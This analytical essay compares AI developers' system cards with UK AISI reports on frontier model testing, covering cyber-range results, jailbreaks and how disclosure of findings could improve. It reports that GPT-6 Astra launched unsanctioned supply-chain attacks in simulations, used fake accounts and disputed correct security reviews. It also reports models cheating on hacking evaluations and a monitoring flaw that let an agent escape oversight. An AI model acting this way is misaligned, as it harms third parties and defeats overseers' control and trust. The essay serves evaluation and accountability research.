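In April 2026 UK AISI published separate accounts of the hacking abilities of two models from rival companies. One, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, appeared soon after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

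The institute limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks, as OpenAI's card later did for GPT-5.5. Its simulation was also easier than a real network because it did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

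These results give readers a government measurement to compare with Anthropic's own. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card puts its "External testing" section under autonomy and covers hacking in a separate chapter, so someone looking for outside evidence on hacking should check both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card also supports the institute's account, since it gives three of ten as the best previous result on the same range, which matches the figure for Mythos Preview.

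But UK AISI's post leaves out some details about access that readers would want from a card. It doesn't say whether the institute had Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, which checkpoint it tested, or whether the model's safeguards were on.

For GPT-5.5, the card and the institute's account describe the same kinds of test but give different numbers:

| Result | First published figure | Later figure |
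|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones | 1 of 10, in OpenAI's card | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10, with a newer checkpoint |
| Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks | 73% | 68.6% |

The figure of two in ten comes from Digital Today, a Korean technology news site that covered UK AISI's post on GPT-5.5. In a later post, the institute gave three in ten. It may have repeated the test, used another version of the model or counted the runs differently. If the two figures come from separate sets of ten attempts, chance alone could explain the difference. A model that succeeds 20% of the time will score one, two or three out of ten in about three-quarters of such sets. The three figures support only the claim that GPT-5.5 sometimes completes the attack but usually fails.

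The number 71.4% has different meanings in the two accounts of the expert-level results. OpenAI's card uses it for the share of tasks that the older GPT-5.4 solved at least once in five attempts, while Digital Today reports it as GPT-5.5's average success rate. The card's figure for GPT-5.5 is 90.5%, which is higher because a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts works. That measure is relevant when an attacker can keep trying, while the average shows how reliable the model is. The two figures for GPT-5.5 are therefore compatible, but anyone who compared them might think that OpenAI had inflated the result.

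Which model scored higher also depends on the figures used. Digital Today gives Mythos Preview an average of 68.6%, just below GPT-5.5, but the institute's earlier post gives 73%, just above it. If the set had 21 tasks, as the card's percentages suggest, and each model tried each task five times, the gap between 68.6% and 71.4% would be three successes in 105 attempts. OpenAI's card quotes the institute as judging GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on these tasks, with a lead within the margin of error. UK AISI's list of posts calls GPT-5.5 "one of the strongest models we have tested". Both descriptions are defensible, but the one in the list is safer to repeat.

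The institute's account also describes a reverse-engineering task, which involves working out how a program functions without its source code. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. The institute estimated that an expert would need about 12 hours. According to The Decoder, the institute thinks that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't avoid the risk just by not training a model to hack, which is a broader point than a card for one model would normally include.

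The results for Mythos Preview show how quickly a measurement can go out of date. The rise from three successes to six between checkpoints could be luck, but the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. The institute concluded that a later version of the same model can change its estimate of what the best systems can do. The test results in a system card therefore apply to the version the testers had, which may not be the only version with that model's name.

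### GPT-6 Astra: 12% or 29.2%

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, reports that the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs, or 12%. UK AISI published its own account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), with a technical report on 28 September. Constantin (2026) gives a higher figure of 29.2% in the headline of *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

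The institute's post explains that the testers had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block this kind of activity. The card left this unclear. The results therefore show what the model tried to do without the classifiers, and the public product might have stopped some of the attacks.

More importantly, the post compares Astra with older models, which UK AISI's section of the card did not do. UK AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Constantin reports that Sol completed an attack in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, although GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of tests. On these figures, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol, its predecessor.

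This is hard to reconcile with the claim at the front of the card that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI had good evidence for this from its own tests, but Sol did better than Astra on the institute's test. The claim should have included an exception, and readers of the card had no way to know that.

OpenAI may not have had the comparison by 3 September. Skill may also explain part of the difference, since a supply-chain attack takes many steps and a weaker model might start one but fail to finish. But the figures are now public, and neither point resolves the conflict. The card's change log runs to 29 September, the day after the institute's post, and lists no change to UK AISI's section.

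It is less clear why the institute's account gives 29.2% for Astra when the card gives 12%. In 500 runs, 29.2% would be 146 attacks, more than twice the number in the card. There are several possible explanations:

- Chance is too small to account for it. With 60 attacks in 499 runs, the true rate under those conditions is probably between about 9% and 15%.
- Different rules in the prompt don't seem to explain it either, because the card's 12% already comes from the looser condition, in which the instructions didn't mention the internet.
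- The scoring may differ, but the obvious difference points the wrong way. Constantin's figure covers "full" attacks, and a stricter definition would normally produce a lower rate.
- The institute may have used different scenarios. Astra's behaviour varied greatly between them, and on the ten most likely to provoke an attack it went through with one in 26 of 50 runs. A set with more scenarios like these would give a higher overall rate.
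- The institute may have changed the simulation or tested another version of the model. When the card came out, it was still running experiments on whether Astra attacked because it had noticed that the targets were fake.

A change in the scenarios or the simulation seems the most likely of these, but this is a guess. The conditions described in the institute's 32-page technical report are the place to start reconciling the numbers. Until they are reconciled, quoting each figure with its source is safer than treating the later one as a correction.

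The two accounts also give different impressions of how well clear instructions work. In the card, clear instructions reduced attacks from 12% of runs to 0.4%, which makes the problem look almost solved. In the later account, the institute applied clearer instructions to the ten most provocative scenarios, and attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, a large improvement that still left Astra attacking in about 8% of runs.

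Constantin also describes behaviour that makes the attacks look more deliberate. Astra used additional fake accounts to post comments supporting its malicious code, and in some runs it disputed correct security reviews. It justified its attacks by saying that they would do no harm, that no rule forbade them, or that it had no other way to finish the task.

The card also reports that Astra sometimes went ahead after asking for permission and getting only an automated reply. According to Constantin, the reply was to use its best judgement. A person might also take that as permission, so these cases are weaker evidence of disobedience than the card's wording suggests. They are still worrying, because good judgement should have ruled out planting malicious code in a stranger's project.

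### The hacking report of December 2026

The Astra card does not attribute any results on hacking ability to UK AISI. The institute published some on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and an accompanying paper. Zero Energy is its hardest simulated company network so far. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose security design had been reviewed and which contained no deliberately planted way in. The designers of older ranges, such as The Last Ones, had planted weaknesses for an attacker to find.

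GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and that a fault in the test equipment stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours and 18 minutes, with an estimated computing cost of $50.

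The result fits the "Critical" rating for hacking that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra in its card. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second condition.

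The institute's report adds something that the card's outside evidence lacked. Irregular, the private company that tested Astra's hacking ability for the card, found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts had seen such attacks in their laboratory, where Astra broke out of the official release of a browser and took control of a hardened operating system. Readers in September therefore had to rely on OpenAI for the most important evidence. The findings of Irregular and the institute don't contradict each other, because Irregular tested Astra against individual pieces of software and hardware, while the institute tested it against a network of connected parts.

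The report isn't full confirmation, because the result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

OpenAI had also given its model the most serious rating available, so the institute's work supports a warning. The check would have been more demanding if OpenAI had rated the model as safe. It is unclear from the report whether the institute could have supplied a hacking result for the September card. As of December, UK AISI had published no comparable result for an Anthropic model, but it expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy later.

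### Tests without a public report

Most government tests have no public report to compare with a card. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. The titles and summaries in the institute's list of posts name only five models from American companies that it had tested by then: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. They don't name Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 or GPT-5, although the developers' cards acknowledge government testing of all four.

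Joint reports by the British and American institutes have become especially rare. After o1, the list includes only one joint assessment of a particular model, a July 2026 report on the Chinese model Kimi K3. For American models, readers have since had to rely on the developers, UK AISI alone or the press.

The trends report can't fill the gap because it combines results from many models and isn't meant to compare particular models or developers. For example, the institute found that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. This is strong evidence that safeguards can improve, but the report doesn't name the models, so readers can't use the finding to check any company's claims.

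UK AISI reported, without naming the systems, that it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested. OpenAI disclosed in the o3 card that the institute had tested an early version of that model's safeguards, but did not give the result. If o3 was among the systems in the report, as seems likely, the institute found at least one weakness in its safeguards. Readers can draw the same conclusion about any other card from before late 2025 that mentions the institute's safeguard tests without giving the outcome.

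Sometimes the card is the fuller source. UK AISI's list of posts has none devoted to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's card reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. If OpenAI had left that passage out, the public would have been much less likely to learn about the jailbreaks. Astra's card gives UK AISI's estimate that, without writing out any reasoning, the model could do maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol.

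When a card and a report agree, they may share a source. OpenAI's conclusion about which networks GPT-5.5 could attack closely matches the one UK AISI had already published about Mythos Preview, which suggests that the institute supplied it. An institute's report of the same finding confirms that the developer reported it accurately, but adds no evidence that the finding is right. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had seen models cheat in all of its hacking evaluations. If its staff miss some of the cheating, the scores will be too high in both the card and the report.

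The institutes also choose what to publish. UK AISI withheld its biology results for both models in 2024, and its named reports in 2026 are mostly about hacking, so they are little help in checking a card's claims about biological weapons. The institute does publish material that reflects badly on itself, such as its account of the unsanctioned actions in its July tests. But it depends on companies for early access, and outsiders can't tell how many critical findings it has chosen not to publish.

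## What the passages can show about the testers' influence

Even a reader who has both the developer's card and the institute's own report can rarely tell whether the testing changed a release. Showing that it did requires different evidence for each of four claims: that the institute had access to the model, that it found something, that the developer acted on the finding, and that the developer would not have done so without it.

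| Claim | Text that would support it | A close example |
|---|---|---|
| The institute had access | Its name, the version it had and the dates | o3 card: both institutes named, with the kinds of version they had, but no dates |
| It found something | A specific result credited to it | Astra card: attacks on outside targets in 60 of 499 runs |
| The developer acted on the finding | A particular change linked to that result, ideally with a retest | Anthropic's 2025 post: safeguards restructured after a universal jailbreak, with no retest result |
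| The developer would not have acted otherwise | Records of what it knew and planned before the tester reported | Mythos 5.1 card: outside evaluators, not Anthropic's own tests, caught certain incidents |

A developer can publish a serious finding without indicating that it acted on it. In the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported a UK AISI result showing that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Simula's researchers, who analysed the whole card, counted this among several declines in safety that Anthropic had reported "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The result is good evidence that the institute found a problem, but it doesn't show that Anthropic changed anything in response.

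Publishing the finding was still useful, because outsiders can hold a developer accountable for results it has published. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, cited UK AISI's 12% figure from OpenAI's card to dispute the company's claims about how well aligned the model was.

Outsiders usually can't check such results by repeating the test. Simula could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card because they depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable through the public API. It found similar limits in cards from OpenAI and Google. An institute's result can be even harder to reproduce, since the institute may have tested a version that the public never gets. Readers therefore depend on the institute to confirm that the developer described the result correctly.

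A developer has to link a specific change to a test finding to show that it acted on that finding. In the Astra card's overview, OpenAI wrote that it knew the model was more robust partly from its "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". Readers can't tell from this how much of the work outsiders did, or whether those outsiders included a government.

### What the developer would have done anyway

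Suppose UK AISI reports a jailbreak on 10 May, and on 14 May the company adds a classifier that blocks it. The company then writes in its system card that it added the classifier "following UK AISI's report". That would be true even if the engineers had scheduled the classifier in April, or if the company's own testers had found the same jailbreak on 8 May. The company decides how much of this history to include in the card.

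Even an explicit statement in the card that the company would never have found the jailbreak without UK AISI couldn't establish that claim by itself, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the test. Its staff might have found the flaw a week later, or a customer might have reported it. The company also has conflicting motives, since thanking the institute pleases the government but admitting that its own staff missed a flaw is embarrassing.

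Other evidence can make a claim of influence more or less likely. OpenAI fixed flaws in ChatGPT agent within a day of CAISI's report in 2025. The timing suggests that the report prompted the fix, though OpenAI might have found the flaws later on its own. The release plan, the engineers' log of planned changes, and internal test results from before a tester's report would also help.

How hard the flaw was to find also matters. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this work uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One let an agent escape monitoring entirely if someone changed a single setting that labelled its traffic. "Previously unknown" is stronger evidence of influence than "following METR's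 report", because it means Anthropic had not already found the flaws.

Government testers may have an advantage over AI companies. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out that the institutes have access to national security information that the companies lack. If an institute used secret knowledge of a weapon to find a flaw, the company could hardly have found it the same way. But a company is least likely to be able to publish findings like these, so the best evidence of an institute's influence may stay secret.

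A developer can publish a detailed argument for a model's safety without making clear what role it played in the release. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They also read Google's safety framework and the model card, but still couldn't tell whether the company had used the argument in its deployment decision or meant it only as exploratory research. They recommended that reviewers ask developers which decisions a safety argument is meant to support. Developers could answer the same question about an institute's test with one sentence in the system card.

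### Influence without a finding

A test can affect a release even if it finds no fault and prompts no repair. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that outside evaluators can help confirm that a company's own testing methods work. For example, a company may not know whether its model scored badly on a biology test because the model is weak or because the test is poor. If an institute gets the same result by another method, the company may release the model sooner or with lighter safeguards than it would have otherwise.

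Testers can also influence a developer before testing begins. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the possibility of an unannounced inspection could encourage companies to keep up good practices. Similarly, a company that expects UK AISI to attack its classifiers may attack them first and fix what it finds. The institute might then find little, partly because of its own influence, and would get no credit for that influence in the system card.

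A clean result, however, may reflect the company's choice of what to submit. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who can decide when reviews happen may arrange them mainly when they expect favourable findings.

### What a bare acknowledgement is worth

This example uses invented numbers to estimate how much a reader can learn from a card that names an institute but reports none of its findings. If the institutes make a serious finding in 30% of the models they test, a reader who hasn't yet opened the card should put the chance of a serious finding at 30%.

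Now suppose that companies omit serious findings 40% of the time and print a bare acknowledgement instead. When there is no serious finding, they print a bare acknowledgement 90% of the time. Out of 100 tested models, 30 have a serious finding, and 12 of those get a bare acknowledgement. Of the 70 models without a serious finding, 63 get a bare acknowledgement. A model with a bare acknowledgement therefore has a 12 in 75, or 16%, chance of having a serious finding, compared with 30% for all tested models, so the reader can be somewhat reassured.

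This reassurance depends on companies printing most of the bad news. If confidentiality rules lead them to print a bare acknowledgement 90% of the time whatever the institute found, 27 of the 30 models with a serious finding get one, along with the same 63 of the others. The chance is then 27 in 90, or 30%, which is where the reader started. A company might also advertise clean results and hide bad ones, in which case a bare acknowledgement should worry the reader:

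| What companies do | Bare acknowledgement after a serious finding | Bare acknowledgement after no serious finding | Chance that a bare acknowledgement hides a serious finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print most serious findings | 40% | 90% | 16% |
| Keep nearly everything confidential | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Advertise good results and hide bad ones | 90% | 40% | 49% |

The answer depends only on the starting figure and the ratio between the two rates. If both rates were 10%, the chance would still be 30%. Outsiders don't know the real rates, which probably differ between companies and between subjects, so they can't tell which row a particular card belongs in.

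The starting figure of 30% may also be far too low for some tests. By December 2025, UK AISI had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested. If a reader counts any safeguard weakness as a serious finding, 95% is a more sensible starting figure. With the rates in the first row of the table, a bare acknowledgement would lower it only to 89%.

The chance that a bare acknowledgement omits a change the institute caused is smaller still. If the company acts on two-thirds of the serious findings it leaves out of its cards, but would have made half of those changes anyway, the 16% from the first case falls to about 5%. This leaves out any influence the institute had without making a serious finding, so it isn't an estimate of the institute's whole effect.

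### Proposals for more informative passages

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods. The simplest improvement would be to state which version of the model the institute had, what access it had and when. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an option of doing most of the testing on "proxy" models, which are similar to the final model but available earlier. Details of the version and access would matter more in that case, and readers would also need to know how similar the proxy was.

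Dates would show whether a result arrived in time to affect the release. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that reports of AI evaluations include a timeline from the test to the release, showing who received the results at each stage. It also proposes that they indicate whether anyone tested earlier versions without reporting the results.

The most detailed of these proposals is STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Reviewers give a card one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The criteria cover the exact version tested, the safeguards that were on, how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and any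 notable disagreements about what the results meant. An institute's disagreement with the company's reassuring conclusion would therefore belong in the card.

The STREAM criterion most relevant to influence is whether the company states what results would have proved its conclusion wrong, and whether it registered them in advance. Suppose a company announces before testing that it will add stronger safeguards if the score from UK AISI's test passes a certain level. If the score passes that level and the company adds the safeguards, readers have much better evidence that the test caused the change than an explanation written afterwards would give them. The company might still have added them anyway.

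The standard covers benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of test questions or tasks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient for attacks on safeguards or for uplift studies. It also assesses only how a test is reported, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a badly designed test.

Governments' shared guidance doesn't yet fill these gaps. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It excludes safeguard testing, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results, so it would not have helped anyone write up UK AISI's jailbreaks or Astra's attacks on outside targets. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post by ISED, a Canadian member of the network, is broader. It recommends that evaluators explain the purpose and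 limits of a test, the model's settings and any conflicts of interest.

Another proposal is to let testers control the wording of their findings. OpenAI currently sends evaluators its summaries before publication but decides the final text. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators who work inside a company keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could correct errors and ask for narrow redactions, and the evaluators would tell readers whether any redaction affected their conclusions. In a system card, a short statement approved by the institute would serve a similar purpose, as METR's full statement did in the Mythos 5.1 card.

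A list of findings with their status would best show whether the developer acted on them. OpenAI has already published something similar for gpt-oss, a model with public weights. Outside assessors reviewed how the company had estimated the worst misuse of the model, and their feedback led it to change its method. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This was not a government test, but the same format would work for an institute's findings.

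A short entry in such a list could read: "Universal jailbreak for cyber requests. Reported by UK AISI on 10 May. Not previously known to us. Blocked on 14 May. UK AISI repeated the attack on 16 May and it failed." This invented entry covers the finding, the response and the retest, and "not previously known to us" is the strongest evidence a card can reasonably give that the institute made a difference. A company could also mark a finding as disputed or still open, so that readers don't assume it fixed everything.

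### Security, trade secrets and voluntary access

Security is the strongest reason to leave something out. ISED suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers, who may need the full attack to fix the weakness. Under STREAM, a company can leave sensitive details out of its card if it shows them to an independent party, such as an AI institute, and prints that party's statement about them. This works less well when the institute ran the test itself, because it would be vouching for its own work, though it could still confirm that the public summary was fair.

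An unfixed flaw is harder to disclose, because attackers would learn from an entry such as "universal jailbreak, not yet fixed" that there was something to look for, even if the entry left out the method. OpenAI took that risk in its GPT-5 card, but a company could reasonably wait until it had fixed the flaw and then add the entry with its original date. The institutes also need to protect their test methods, but publishing the version tested and the dates of access would not reveal them.

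Trade secrecy covers a wider range of material. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, including unreleased snapshots. A private tester that had access only to an early checkpoint could therefore still need permission to publish its results after the model launched. The agreement's terms are also confidential. These excerpts come from contracts with private assessors, not with the institutes.

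Companies have legitimate secrets, such as how they train a model or configure a monitor. But the developer and the institute usually both know the facts that a better passage would contain, so the developer could print them without telling the institute anything new. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their own evaluations with national institutes. Delayed disclosure could also help. One of OpenAI's excerpts lifts confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets. That would be too late to inform a release but soon enough to check what the company had written about it. Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact sensitive material but not merely unfavourable findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar limit.

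The hardest objection to answer is that the institutes depend on voluntary access. If every serious finding had to appear in a card, some companies might submit fewer models or give testers less access. The British institute was itself careful about disclosure in its early days. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported in May 2024 that the institute had declined to say publicly which companies' models it had tested. An institute may reasonably prefer a private warning that leads to a repair over a public one that loses it access to the company's next model.

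Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause as a compromise. It would let a developer block publication of a review's findings but not of its purpose and dates. They acknowledge that the public could then be told only that a review had occurred, which may create a false sense of security. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but readers would get only a bare acknowledgement in the cases where they most need the findings.

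It makes more sense to start with facts that a company loses little by disclosing, namely which version was tested, what access the testers had, when they tested it and whether the company is withholding any results. An institute could ask every developer for the same facts, so that no company looked worse than its rivals for answering. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are already expected to tell the regulator how outside evaluators informed a release, so some developers will have to write much of this down anyway. A list of findings would take more negotiation, and an institute that can't require access can push for one only as far as companies will tolerate.
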